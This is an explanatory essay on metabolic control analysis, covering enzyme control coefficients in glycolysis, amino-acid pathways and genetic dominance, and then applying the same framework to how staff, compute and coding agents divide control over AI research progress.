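Demand for ATP probably explains more. Glycolysis makes ATP and the rest of the cell uses it, so much of the control may lie outside the pathway, although biochemists spent decades looking for the limiting step inside it. When researchers gave the bacterium *Escherichia coli* an enzyme that simply breaks down ATP, glycolysis sped up. *Metabolic Engineering of Microorganisms to Produce Pyruvate and Derived Compounds* (2023) describes mutations in *E. coli*'s own machinery for making ATP that doubled the glycolytic flux. The same review mentions an experiment on *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used in cheese-making, in which researchers varied GAPDH, an enzyme in the middle of glycolysis, between 59% and 210% of its normal activity and measured no effect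 on the flux.

### One enzyme at a time, then five together

Biologists already knew before Schaaff's experiments that the five-enzyme pathway yeast uses to make the amino acid tryptophan was hard to speed up. They had raised and lowered the levels of single enzymes in yeast with four copies of each gene, and the flux had not noticeably changed. Tryptophan inhibits the first enzyme, and without that inhibition the pathway could have made three times as much tryptophan as the cell was using.

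In 1992 Niederberger and colleagues tested each of the five enzymes again. They first reduced the number of gene copies for each, then increased it with a multi-copy vector, a small piece of DNA that a cell carries in many copies. Neither change affected the flux much. When they put all five genes on one vector, the flux rose substantially, by more than the sum of the separate effects.

The chain from the previous section, in which the steps' times add up, behaves the same way. If it has five equal steps, making one of them ten times as fast raises the flux by 22%. Five such gains would add up to 110%, but making all five steps ten times as fast raises the flux by 900%. Each improvement increases the effect of the next, because the remaining slow steps take up a larger share of the total time. Speeding up four of the five gives 3.6 times the original flux, and speeding up the fifth as well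 gives 10 times. Someone who tested the enzymes one at a time and gave up on those with small effects would have missed this larger gain.

Boosting several enzymes together does not always work, as the arginine and glycolysis experiments show. The tryptophan and arginine pathways both have feedback from the end product, so feedback alone cannot explain why the joint boost increased production so much more for tryptophan than for arginine.

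Inhibiting several enzymes at once also has a combined effect. In cancer cells, researchers inhibited three glycolytic enzymes that each had little control over the flux, and together the inhibitors reduced it significantly.

### Four steps out of twelve

Some pathways divide control less evenly. In *Four Key Steps Control Glycolytic Flux in Mammalian Cells* (2018), Tanner and colleagues overexpressed the enzymes for each of the twelve steps between glucose outside the cell and the lactic acid the cell releases, using two mammalian cell lines. Four steps had substantial control over the flux: glucose uptake, the hexokinase and phosphofructokinase reactions, and lactic acid export. Each step in the lower half of glycolysis had little control.

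Phosphofructokinase seemed to make no difference in yeast, but it does matter in these cells, where it shares control with three other steps. One of them is the last step in the pathway, which biologists would overlook if they assumed that control lies near the start.

Cells themselves seem to make more of the enzymes for all four steps together. Tanner and colleagues used light to switch on Ras, a gene that drives many cancers when it mutates, and the cells quickly made more of the enzymes for exactly these steps. Human tumours also consistently have more of at least one version of each enzyme. This may be why tumours use so much sugar.

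Other researchers disagree about which steps matter. In *Quantitative determinants of aerobic glycolysis identify flux through the enzyme GAPDH*, Shestov and colleagues (2014) simulated glycolysis with many sets of plausible values. Within the pathway, GAPDH had the most positive control on average, but ATP consumption had more influence than any glycolytic enzyme. Tanner and colleagues later found no control at GAPDH. *Computational Modeling of the Metabolic States Regulated by the Kinase Akt* reports that most of the control lies in ATP use in one model of red blood cells, but in glucose uptake and the first few enzymes in models of rat liver cancer cells.

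Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between cells, but some of it comes from how much of the cell the modeller includes. *Virtual Cell and Metabolic Control Analysis* (2026) compares models of the same pathway that include different amounts of the surrounding cell. When a model contains only glycolysis and holds ATP and related molecules constant, hexokinase and phosphofructokinase have almost all the control, which is the textbook answer. But if ATP never changes, its consumption can't affect the flux, so demand can't have any control in this model.

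I would trust an experiment on whole cells over these models when the two disagree, because the cell includes everything the modeller might have left out.

 Whole-cell experiments have their own weakness, which is that the cell may respond to the extra enzyme in ways nobody measured.

### When one step does have most of the control

The clearest case of a single dominant step comes from a genetically engineered bacterium. In *Exploring metabolic engineering design principles for the photosynthetic production of lactic acid* (2014), Angermayr, van der Woude and colleagues modified *Synechocystis*, which lives on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They gave it another bacterium's gene for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that turns pyruvate, an ordinary metabolic intermediate, into lactic acid. They then compared strains with different amounts of the enzyme.

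| Enzyme activity (standard strain = 1) | Lactic acid flux (standard strain = 1) | Control coefficient of the enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1.78 | 1.87 | 0.84 |
| 5.25 | 4.69 | 0.59 |
| 7.59 | 5.21 | 0.50 |

Angermayr and colleagues got the coefficients by fitting a curve of the form

$$J = J_{\max}\,\frac{e}{K + e}$$

where *K* is the amount of enzyme that gives half the maximum flux. For this curve, the control coefficient is the fraction of the maximum flux that the cell has not yet reached:

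$$C = \frac{K}{K+e} = 1 - \frac{J}{J_{\max}}$$

They estimated the maximum flux at 13 ± 3.3 times the standard strain's, so the coefficients at the bottom of the table are less certain than their two decimal places suggest.

At first, the enzyme had nearly all the control because it was new and scarce and drew on a much larger flow. Only about 5% of the carbon in the standard strain went into lactic acid. In the previous section's branched example, an enzyme's coefficient equalled the share of material going to its competitor. That would give about 0.95 here, and Angermayr and colleagues measured 0.91. Other biologists have found similarly dominant enzymes after adding pathways for ethanol or ethylene to such bacteria.

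Control then shifted, much as the theory predicts. Adding a second enzyme, pyruvate kinase, which makes pyruvate, had little effect on lactic acid production in a strain with little lactate dehydrogenase, but in a strain with much more of it, production rose almost fivefold, from 0.053 to 0.251 millimoles per gram of cells per hour.

That gain is larger than an unbranched chain would allow. With lactate dehydrogenase holding half the control, speeding up all the other steps of such a chain could at most double the flux. But *Synechocystis* has a branched metabolism, and the extra pyruvate kinase drew carbon away from growth. The share of carbon going into lactic acid rose from about 19% to 50%, while the cells grew more slowly. The Amdahl's law limit does not apply when a system can divert material from one use to another.

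Boosting a single enzyme can also work in a pathway that evolved naturally, if researchers first measure which enzyme has the largest effect. *Determination of key enzymes for threonine synthesis* describes how researchers rebuilt the pathway for the amino acid threonine in a test tube and varied each enzyme. LysC had the largest effect, and overexpressing it in living cells gave about 30% more threonine, although the researchers ran that comparison only twice.

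In longer pathways, improving one reaction tends to help only up to a point. *Biosynthesis and Microbial Production of Carminic Acid* (2026) reviews attempts to make a red dye in microbes, which takes at least eight enzymatic reactions. Each improvement has usually brought a modest gain before control moved to another reaction.

### Why most harmful mutations are recessive

Kacser and Burns proposed an explanation for an old puzzle in genetics, which is why people with one broken copy of a gene are often healthy. Humans have two copies of most genes. A mutation is recessive if one normal copy is enough to hide its effect, and dominant if a single mutated copy has a visible effect. Most mutations that disable an enzyme are recessive. People with phenylketonuria, for example, have two faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid phenylalanine, so they cannot break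 it down properly. Carriers have one faulty copy and half the normal amount of the enzyme, yet Cornish-Bowden (2017), in *Abstracts from the 3rd Conference on Aneuploidy and Cancer*, notes that they are as healthy as people with two normal copies.

The geneticist R. A. Fisher had proposed that natural selection favoured other genes that masked the harm. Sewall Wright replied that such selection would be too weak, and that metabolism itself explained the masking. *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance* (2018) describes Kacser and Burns's 1981 theory as an extension of Wright's.

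The formula for large changes shows why losing half an enzyme can be so different from losing all of it:

| Enzyme remaining | Flux if *C* = 0.05 | Flux if *C* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 1% | 17% | 2% |
| none | 0 | 0 |

The second row describes a carrier, and the last describes a person with two completely broken copies of the gene. Porteous (2004), in *A rational treatment of Mendelian genetics*, defends the theory on these grounds and argues that curves of this general shape appear wherever biologists vary one enzyme in a pathway.

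J. B. S. Haldane proposed another possible reason for the flat part of the curve. He suggested that natural selection favours organisms with more enzyme than they normally need, because the surplus protects them against mutations and changes in their environment. On this account, carriers are healthy because they have spare enzyme. *Gene expression drives the evolution of dominance* treats Haldane's explanation as a rival to the metabolic theory.

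### Does the summation theorem guarantee small effects?

In *The control of phenotype*, Bagheri-Chaichian, Hermisson and colleagues argue that Kacser and Burns relied too heavily on the summation theorem. Its derivation adds up the separate effects of very small changes, but a single mutation may halve the amount of an enzyme. For larger changes, the effect of one enzyme depends on the others, and the effects no longer have to add up to one.

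In the three-step chain, for example, with steps of 5, 3 and 2 minutes, halving the speed of one step at a time cuts the flux by 33%, 23% and 17%. Dividing these losses by the 50% reduction in speed gives apparent coefficients of 0.67, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to 1.46. Doubling the speed of one step at a time instead gives apparent coefficients that add up to only 0.62.

Kacser and Burns's conclusion still holds in that chain. Halving a step with coefficient *C* cuts the flux by a fraction *C*/(1 + *C*), so halving a step with little control does little harm. But suppose that two enzymes in a row can each process at most 10 units a minute, and both are working at that limit. Halving either one cuts the flux to 5, while doubling either one leaves it at 10 because the other is still at its limit. The apparent coefficients therefore add up to two when measured by a loss and zero when measured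 by a gain. Adding more steps with the same limit would not protect the pathway, since halving any one of them would still halve the flux.

Bagheri-Chaichian and colleagues studied realistic versions of this problem in two-enzyme pathways. The discrete sum failed when both enzymes were nearly saturated. In their simulations, mutations that changed how fast the enzymes worked could also move control from one enzyme to the other, and either enzyme could end up with all of it.

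They also studied pathways in which the starting material diffuses into the cell at a limited rate. The enzymes' control coefficients don't add up to one there either, but this case weakens Kacser and Burns's argument less. The more control diffusion has, the less the enzymes have, so mutations in them should matter less.

The dispute went back to at least 1987, when Cornish-Bowden pointed out that carriers might not be protected if each enzyme in a pathway had a lower maximum rate than the one before. Kacser answered that such an arrangement was unlikely to arise by chance. Michael Savageau and Albert Sorribas then argued that feedback, branches and interactions between enzymes could also remove the protection, but supporters of metabolic control analysis rejected their models. *Allele Interaction* (2010) raises a different difficulty. Kacser and Burns assumed that a carrier has exactly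 half the normal amount of enzyme, but a cell may regulate its genes to produce more or less.

Bagheri-Chaichian and colleagues accept that the theorem may hold mathematically for very small changes, but they rightly point out that it does not imply that losing half an enzyme is harmless. That depends on the shape of the curve between the normal amount and half of it. For many enzymes the curve seems nearly flat there, as the health of carriers suggests, but evolution may have helped flatten it.

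## Does the theory carry over to AI research, and do the coefficients still add up to one?

A control coefficient can be defined for any process that has a measurable rate and parts that somebody could adjust one at a time, whether or not it involves enzymes. AI research fits that description, at least in principle, and the main terms translate as follows.

| In a metabolic pathway | In AI research |
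|---|---|
| Amount of an enzyme | Amount of an input, such as staff or chips, or capacity at a step, such as testing |
| Flux | Research progress per month |
| Intermediate substance | Backlog of untested ideas, unreviewed code or unanalysed results |
| Elasticity | How much a step speeds up or slows down when a backlog grows by 1% |
| Steady state | Backlogs stay the same size |

The first row of the translation is the least exact. An enzyme normally works at one step of a pathway, but researchers and chips contribute to many steps. An input therefore resembles a nutrient that acts on several enzymes at once, and one can calculate its control over progress in the same way, as a response coefficient.

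Suppose that designing experiments has a control coefficient of 0.3, running them 0.5 and analysing the results 0.2. Staff do all the designing and analysing. Experiments run 0.8% faster with 1% more chips, and 0.2% faster with 1% more staff to look after them. The control coefficient of staff is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and that of chips is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Running experiments has more control than any other step, yet chips have less control than staff, so running experiments can be the bottleneck even when compute is not.

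The coefficients of the two inputs add up to one in this example because the coefficients of the steps do, and because 1% more of both inputs makes every step 1% faster. Neither condition is certain to hold in real research.

### Backlogs in place of intermediates

The best evidence of backlogs in research comes from a survey of 637 scientists in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

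Some of the saved time also turns into work at a later step. According to Codreanu's figures, which Hall quotes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users.

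Many of these scientists test their ideas on physical materials, while AI companies test theirs on computers, so an AI company's backlog is more likely to consist of experiments waiting for chips. But Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the lab's researchers and engineers, similarly calls validation the new bottleneck in science and asks how anyone will check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

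How control is divided between the two steps depends on how each responds to the backlog of ideas. Suppose that when the backlog grows by 1%, researchers produce new ideas 0.3% more slowly because some of them stop to help with testing, and testing becomes 0.1% more productive because the testers have more ideas to choose from. The connectivity theorem then gives idea generation a control coefficient of 0.25 and testing one of 0.75. If researchers produced ideas at the same rate whatever the backlog, and the testers still gained a little from a wider choice, idea generation would have all the control.

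If neither step responds at all, the backlog keeps growing. Each step then runs at its own rate and there is no steady state, so the summation theorem in its plain form doesn't apply. The 41% of scientists with growing backlogs may be in this position, or they may be on the way to a new steady state with a longer queue. One survey isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Backlogs also differ from chemical intermediates because an enzyme uses up each molecule it works on, while a hundred researchers can use the same idea. Many untested ideas aren't worth testing, either. A backlog can therefore double without giving the testers much more to work with, which is a reason to expect testing to respond only weakly to the backlog's length.

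### Control as a share of the budget

Economics seems to have an equivalent of the summation theorems, although some reference works on biochemistry state that nobody has found one. If doubling all of a firm's inputs doubles its output, the firm has constant returns to scale. Euler's theorem then applies as it did to enzymes, and the elasticities of output with respect to the inputs add up to one. Economists have used this result since the 1890s, when they were trying to work out whether wages, rent and interest would together use up a firm's whole revenue.

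Doubling every enzyme in a cell doubles every reaction rate at unchanged metabolite concentrations, so the scaling follows from the chemistry, whereas constant returns to scale in a firm are an assumption that needs justification.

Cunningham and colleagues use the economic version to connect control with money. They combine researchers, experiment compute and inference compute into a single index of research effort, *R*, and suppose that a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs that reaches a given *R*. Let *X*ᵢ be the amount of input *i* and *p*ᵢ its price. At the cheapest mix,

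$$p_i = \mu \, \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort and has the same value for every input. If extra effort cost less through chips than through staff, the company could spend a little less on staff and a little more on chips, and get the same research for less money.

Multiplying both sides by *X*ᵢ turns the left-hand side into the company's spending on input *i*. Dividing by total spending then gives the input's share of the budget, *S*ᵢ, and μ cancels out:

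$$S_i = \frac{\dfrac{\partial R}{\partial X_i} X_i}{\dfrac{\partial R}{\partial X_1} X_1 + \dots + \dfrac{\partial R}{\partial X_n} X_n}$$

Under constant returns, Euler's theorem says that the bottom of this fraction equals *R*. What remains is the elasticity of research effort with respect to input *i*, or in the language of metabolism, the input's control coefficient:

$$S_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}\,\frac{X_i}{R} = C_i$$

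For example, a company might spend $60 million on experiment compute, $30 million on staff and $10 million on inference compute for its agents. Increasing all three by 1% would cost another $1 million and add 1% to research effort. If this is the cheapest mix for that much research effort, an extra dollar adds the same amount of effort wherever the company spends it. A 1% increase in experiment compute costs $0.6 million, so it adds 0.6% to research effort. A 1% increase in staff adds 0.3%, and a 1% increase in inference compute adds 0.1%.

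Suppose that the budget is the same but the control coefficients are really 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If the company moves $1 million from staff to experiment compute, it loses 3.3% of its staff and gains 1.7% more compute. The staff loss reduces research effort by 0.5% and the added compute increases it by 1.3%, for a net increase of about 0.8%. A company that noticed this would keep moving money until the gain disappeared.

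### A cell's protein budget

Biochemists found much the same result for cells, whose limited resource is protein rather than dollars. *Enzyme economy in metabolic networks* (Liebermeister, 2014) describes an analysis by Edda Klipp and Reinhart Heinrich of a cell that divides a fixed total amount of enzyme among the steps of a pathway to get the largest possible flux. In the best division, each enzyme's control coefficient is proportional to its amount.

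The reasoning is almost the same as for the company. If the division is the best possible, moving a little protein from one enzyme to another can't increase the flux, so an extra unit of any enzyme must raise the flux *J* by the same amount. Multiplying that amount by *e*ᵢ/*J* gives a control coefficient proportional to *e*ᵢ, the amount of the enzyme. Since the coefficients add up to one, each must equal the enzyme's share of the total:

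$$C_i = \frac{e_i}{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}$$

Liebermeister extended the idea to enzymes with different costs and to cells that maximise something other than one flux. In an optimised cell, a small percentage increase in any active enzyme brings a benefit equal to its cost. Every active enzyme has a cost, so each must improve the cell's performance. An optimised cell would stop making an enzyme that didn't.

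The three-step chain from earlier, in which the steps took 5, 3 and 2 minutes, shows what such an optimum looks like. Suppose that each step starts with one unit of enzyme, or in a company with one unit of money, and that doubling the amount at a step halves its time. The best way to divide the three units is in proportion to the square roots of 5, 3 and 2:

| | Step A | Step B | Step C | Total time |
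|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division: share of the budget | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Equal division: control coefficient | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 10 minutes |
| Best division: share of the budget | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | |
| Best division: control coefficient | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 9.66 minutes |

The best division of enzyme gives more to the slowest step, which reduces that step's control. The coefficients become closer to equal, but they still differ because improving step A takes more enzyme than improving step C.

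The same pressure would tend to remove a single bottleneck in a company. If experiment compute had all the control and staff had none, the company could hire fewer people, buy more chips and progress faster, until a shortage of staff also slowed it down. A well-managed company should therefore never pay much for an input with almost no control. Since AI companies buy several expensive inputs, the cost-share result predicts that control is spread among them about as widely as their spending.

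### When spending is a poor guide to control

The prediction holds only as far as companies minimise their costs. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that some may not, but say spending shares would still reflect a company's beliefs about what each input adds. Those beliefs deserve some weight, because the people who hold them know the work and have money at stake, though a whole industry could overrate compute for years.

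The three-step chain is another reason to be cautious about estimating control from spending shares. A company that divided its budget equally would estimate each step's control at 0.33, when the true figures were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Switching to the best division would let it finish each item only 3.4% sooner. Few managers would notice a difference that small, so even a competent company might have spending shares far from its control coefficients.

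Prices can also change faster than a company's purchases. In the invented budget, suppose the price of computing power falls by half while the company keeps the same staff and number of chips. At the new prices, experiment compute makes up 46% of the budget instead of 60%, but its control coefficient is still 0.6 because nothing about the research has changed. The budget share and the coefficient would match again only after the company adjusted its purchases, and large chip orders or rounds of hiring can take months.

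The right mix may change too quickly for anyone to follow. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI had bought the cheapest mix throughout, the control held by that use of compute would also have grown about 100-fold relative to other uses over those six months. It seems more likely that OpenAI was adjusting its spending to catch up with tools that had already become useful.

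Something similar happens in cells that haven't had time to adapt. Lactate dehydrogenase had most of the control in Angermayr's engineered bacteria, where natural selection had never adjusted its amount. Selection would have favoured faster growth over more lactic acid, so even a cell optimised by selection would not divide its protein to maximise lactic acid production.

The derivation also assumes that a buyer can adjust each input in small amounts. A company can't easily buy 1% of a data centre or hire 1% of a research director. Liebermeister describes an extreme case in cells, a "locked state" in which a pathway has no enzymes and no flux. Adding a little of one enzyme brings no benefit because the others are missing, so a cell that changes only in small steps stays in this state, even though a pathway with plenty of every enzyme might be far better. A company could likewise find that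 coding agents don't help without automated tests, and that automated tests aren't worth building without the agents.

Companies don't pay for published research or for the time they spend waiting, so these inputs have a budget share of zero however much control they have. Adding up budget shares therefore leaves out their control, which is the same mistake as leaving some of a cell's enzymes out of the sum.

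A strict recipe causes a more basic problem, because the derivation requires output to respond smoothly to each input. Suppose that every experiment needs exactly one researcher and eight chips, and that a company has bought them in that proportion. Adding 1% more researchers or 1% more chips alone does nothing, but losing 1% of either reduces the number of experiments by 1%. The company might spend 30% of its money on researchers and 70% on chips, but neither number predicts the effect of changing one input alone. A company with a strict recipe could therefore have the same evenly spread budget that one would expect if inputs shared control.

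### Twice the research, less than twice the progress

Control coefficients may not add up to one even for a company that spends its budget optimally. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with the production of ordinary goods. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods. A research group that doubles its inputs can also do the same work twice, but a second paper describing the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can work on different useful tasks at the same time and combine the results.

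Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which is also where Cunningham and colleagues start. With *R* for research effort, it says

$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. The dotted *A* is its increase per unit of time. The exponent λ measures how much progress responds to research effort at a given moment, and β measures how much harder a given percentage improvement becomes as algorithms get better.

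If λ is 0.5, doubling all the inputs increases progress by 41%. The control coefficients of the inputs then add up to 0.5, by Euler's theorem. In the invented budget they would be 0.3 for experiment compute, 0.15 for staff and 0.05 for inference compute.

The cost-share result survives in a weaker form. Cunningham and colleagues define *R* to have constant returns, which they are free to do because it is an index that nobody observes directly. Any waste from duplication then goes into λ. Experiment compute still has twice as much control as staff and six times as much as inference compute. The budget shows how control is divided, and λ gives the total:

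$$C_i = \lambda S_i, \qquad C_1 + C_2 + \dots + C_n = \lambda$$

A total below one is therefore harder to interpret in research than in a cell. A total of 0.7 in a cell suggests that the experimenter missed some process, but in an AI company it may only mean that people and machines are repeating one another's work. In principle λ could also be greater than one, for example in a group so small that each extra person fills a serious gap in its skills.

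Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the ratio of λ to β from past progress, which doesn't determine λ itself. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort each roughly triple every year, so the ratio is about one. This fits λ and β both being 1, which means that research divides perfectly among many people but quickly gets harder. Both being 0.3 would fit equally well, and would mean that extra people mostly get in each other's way and the problems get harder only slowly.

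The model also implies that a control coefficient in AI research gives only the immediate change in the pace of progress, starting from today's algorithms. In metabolism, raising the level of an enzyme by 1% moves the pathway to a new flux, where it stays. If an AI company raises its research effort by 1% and keeps it 1% above its previous path, progress speeds up by λ percent at first, but the gain fades because the company uses up the easier improvements sooner. With λ and β both at 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, half of the extra speed is gone after about 15 months. In the end, algorithms are about 1% better than they would have been and improve at the old rate.

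### A ceiling on useful effort

Trammell thinks the usual models still overstate how much adding researchers can speed up progress, because even with a small λ, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, usually several times over.

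Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that helps people or AI systems divide up work and combine the results. One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on a single project. The effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the technology for using them together. In symbols, with *P* for the amount of research effort that current tools can put to use,

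$$R_{\text{effective}} = \min(R, P)$$

As long as *R* is below *P*, the coefficients of staff, chips and agents add up to λ as before. When *R* is above *P*, adding more of any of them has no effect, so their coefficients are all zero and *P* has all the control. Real companies would presumably approach the ceiling gradually, with λ shrinking as extra agents contributed less and less new work. A forecaster who counted only staff and chips would see the total fall towards zero and might not realise why.

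A company can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips it has. Trammell shows why with the example of a model that has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's storage, a device that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

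Large groups of researchers tend to pursue similar ideas. AI agents may be especially prone to this, because copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But AI agents are easier to coordinate in other ways, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore immediately raise the ceiling a great deal. In time, developers may also be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

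Progress after full automation then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, the usual models hold. If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than technology in general, Trammell still expects explosive acceleration, though slower. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

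The factory example is convincing evidence that a ceiling exists, but it gives little indication of how close AI companies are to it. Ten minutes is an extreme case, and Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually mattered more. Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as training NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficiently. Researchers could see when extra agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools change that. Because the time is fixed and short, such an experiment could also separate λ from β, which isn't possible with the historical record.

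### Faster researchers or more of them

The difficulties with duplication concern the number of researchers and chips, so they don't arise when everything becomes faster instead. If thinking, coding, computing and everything else in an AI company ran 1% faster, the company would do exactly the same things in about 1% less time. This is Westerhoff's argument about changing the unit of time, and it holds no matter how badly the research divides among many people.

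The control coefficients for the speed of each process add up to one if every process is included, while those for the number of researchers, agents and chips add up to λ. Heinrich and colleagues drew the same distinction between speeds and amounts in their reply to Ottaway.

The distinction applies to chips as well as people. Trammell points out that training runs and experiments include computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but a series in which each experiment depends on the last gets shorter only through advances such as faster chips. Suppose an improvement takes five month-long experiments, and researchers use the results of each to design the next. A company with a thousand times as many chips would still need five months, but one that ran each experiment twice as fast would need two and a half.

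In Forethought's interviews, researchers imagined a company with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies mental labour by 900, as would 900 copies at ordinary speed. If λ were 0.5 and the number and speed of chips kept pace with the number and speed of the workers, 900 copies of everything would make progress 30 times as fast, while 30 copies of everything at 30 times the speed would make it about 164 times as fast. The interviewers assumed that chips would grow only at the usual rate, so these figures aren't forecasts. But a forecaster who counts AI workers without asking how fast they think could be wrong by a factor of five.

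### A fixed supply of chips

The sum also depends on whether the supply of materials can grow. If a pump feeds a pathway at a fixed rate, the enzymes' coefficients add up to zero instead of one. *Linear analysis near a steady-state of biochemical networks* explains this with Euler's theorem. Doubling every enzyme multiplies the flux by 2 to the power of the sum, which is 2⁰ = 1 here, so the flux doesn't change.

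An AI company that can't get more chips has a fixed inflow of computing hours. If each unit of progress took a fixed number of those hours, the company would be in the same position as the pathway. Staff would have no control, and chips would be the single bottleneck.

But researchers can get more progress out of an hour of computing by choosing better experiments or stopping bad ones early, whereas no enzyme can get more than six carbon atoms out of a molecule of glucose. In the invented budget, where both kinds of compute run on chips, a fixed chip supply leaves the staff's control coefficient unchanged, at 0.3 if λ is 1. If it stayed at 0.3, doubling the staff would make progress 23% faster. A fixed chip supply therefore lowers the sum of the other coefficients to one minus the chips' share, and lowers it to zero only if nobody can use the chips any better.

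When the supply of chips is fixed, experiments and agents also compete for them. Moving 0.1% of the experiment chips to the agents increases the agents' compute by 0.6%, because agents have only a sixth as many chips. The loss to experiments slows research by 0.06%, and the gain to agents speeds it up by 0.06%. The two effects cancel, as expected if the company was already dividing its chips in the best way.

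Shortages also make spending a worse guide to control. Suppose the company would pay twice the going price for more chips, but suppliers have none left. Chips account for 70% of spending in the invented budget. They would account for 82% if valued at what the company would pay, which is a better estimate of their share of control.

Even when the world's supply of chips is fixed, a single company can often get more by outbidding its rivals. It then speeds up partly by slowing the others down, much as one enzyme in a branched pathway takes material from another. A forecaster who measured how much each company speeds up when it buys more chips, and then applied the result to the whole industry, would miss the slowdown at rival companies.

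The supply is closer to fixed over short periods than over long ones. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, it grows by only about 10% in a month, but nearly elevenfold in two years.

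## How is control divided at AI companies today?

No AI company appears to have published measurements of its control coefficients like the ones biologists made for enzymes. Outsiders have to estimate them from budgets, expert judgement, or what happens when something breaks. They estimate that staff have between 25% and 70% of the control over research, and that experiment compute has the rest.

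### Salaries and computing power

A company that buys the cheapest mix of inputs spends on each in proportion to its control. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI used this result to estimate how much control compute has at frontier AI companies. They guessed that 59% to 75% of research spending went to compute and the rest to research staff, and settled on 67% for compute. If research has constant returns, compute has a control coefficient of about 0.67 and staff about 0.33. Duplicated work would lower both figures, but compute would still have twice as much control as staff.

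The same researchers estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year since late 2022, while its staff had grown about 2.3-fold. With coefficients of 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, compute accounts for three quarters of the growth in research effort over that time. With equal coefficients, compute would still account for 60%, because it grew faster. An input can therefore explain most of past growth without having most of the control. The fact that AI progress has followed compute is weak evidence about how much another researcher would add.

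All of this is based on limited data, because AI companies rarely publish what they spend on research. People who tried to reconstruct the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek had to use headcounts that didn't separate researchers from operations staff. To estimate research compute, they took the ratio of research to training compute that the news outlet The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to all four companies in every year.

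Final training runs use a lot of compute, but they turn finished research into a product, so they don't belong in a budget for research effort. According to Epoch AI, they used only a minority of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, but even a minority can distort the estimate. Suppose a company spends 67% of its budget on compute and 33% on staff, and a quarter of the compute goes into final training. Without that quarter, experiments make up 60% of the research budget and staff 40%. An estimate based on the total compute bill would therefore overstate the control of experiment compute.

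### What the agents cost

Epoch AI's estimate has only two inputs, staff and compute. Companies now also use large amounts of inference compute to run coding agents, and the amounts change so quickly that last year's budget is little help. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices it charges customers. By October the median was $2,400, according to OpenAI's November follow-up. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers use up to $23,000 a day. Emberson fitted a trend to the spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

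Calculating a budget share requires the average, which is higher than the median because a few people use far more than the rest. OpenAI's August figures are enough to calculate a minimum. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, so the top tenth each used at least that much. The next four tenths each used at least $600 a day. Even if the other half used nothing, the average was at least $940 a day.

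Suppose that a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day. This salary is only an assumption, but it gives an idea of how fast the shares are moving:

| Agent use per researcher per day | Agents' share of the combined cost of staff and agents |
|---|---|
| $600 (median, mid-August) | 13% |
| $940 (lowest possible average, mid-August) | 19% |
| $2,400 (median, October) | 38% |

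If agents cost 60% as much as staff, as in the last row, adding them to Epoch AI's split lowers experiment compute from 67% of the budget to 56% and staff from 33% to 27.5%. Agents make up the remaining 16.5%. If agent use doubled again and nothing else changed, agents would cost more than staff.

The list price may be wrong for this purpose, because the real cost of running an agent is what the company gives up to run it. If the chips would otherwise serve paying customers, the list price is about right. If they would otherwise stand idle overnight, the agents cost little more than the electricity. If they would otherwise run experiments, the cost is the value of those experiments, which outsiders can't see and the company itself may not know.

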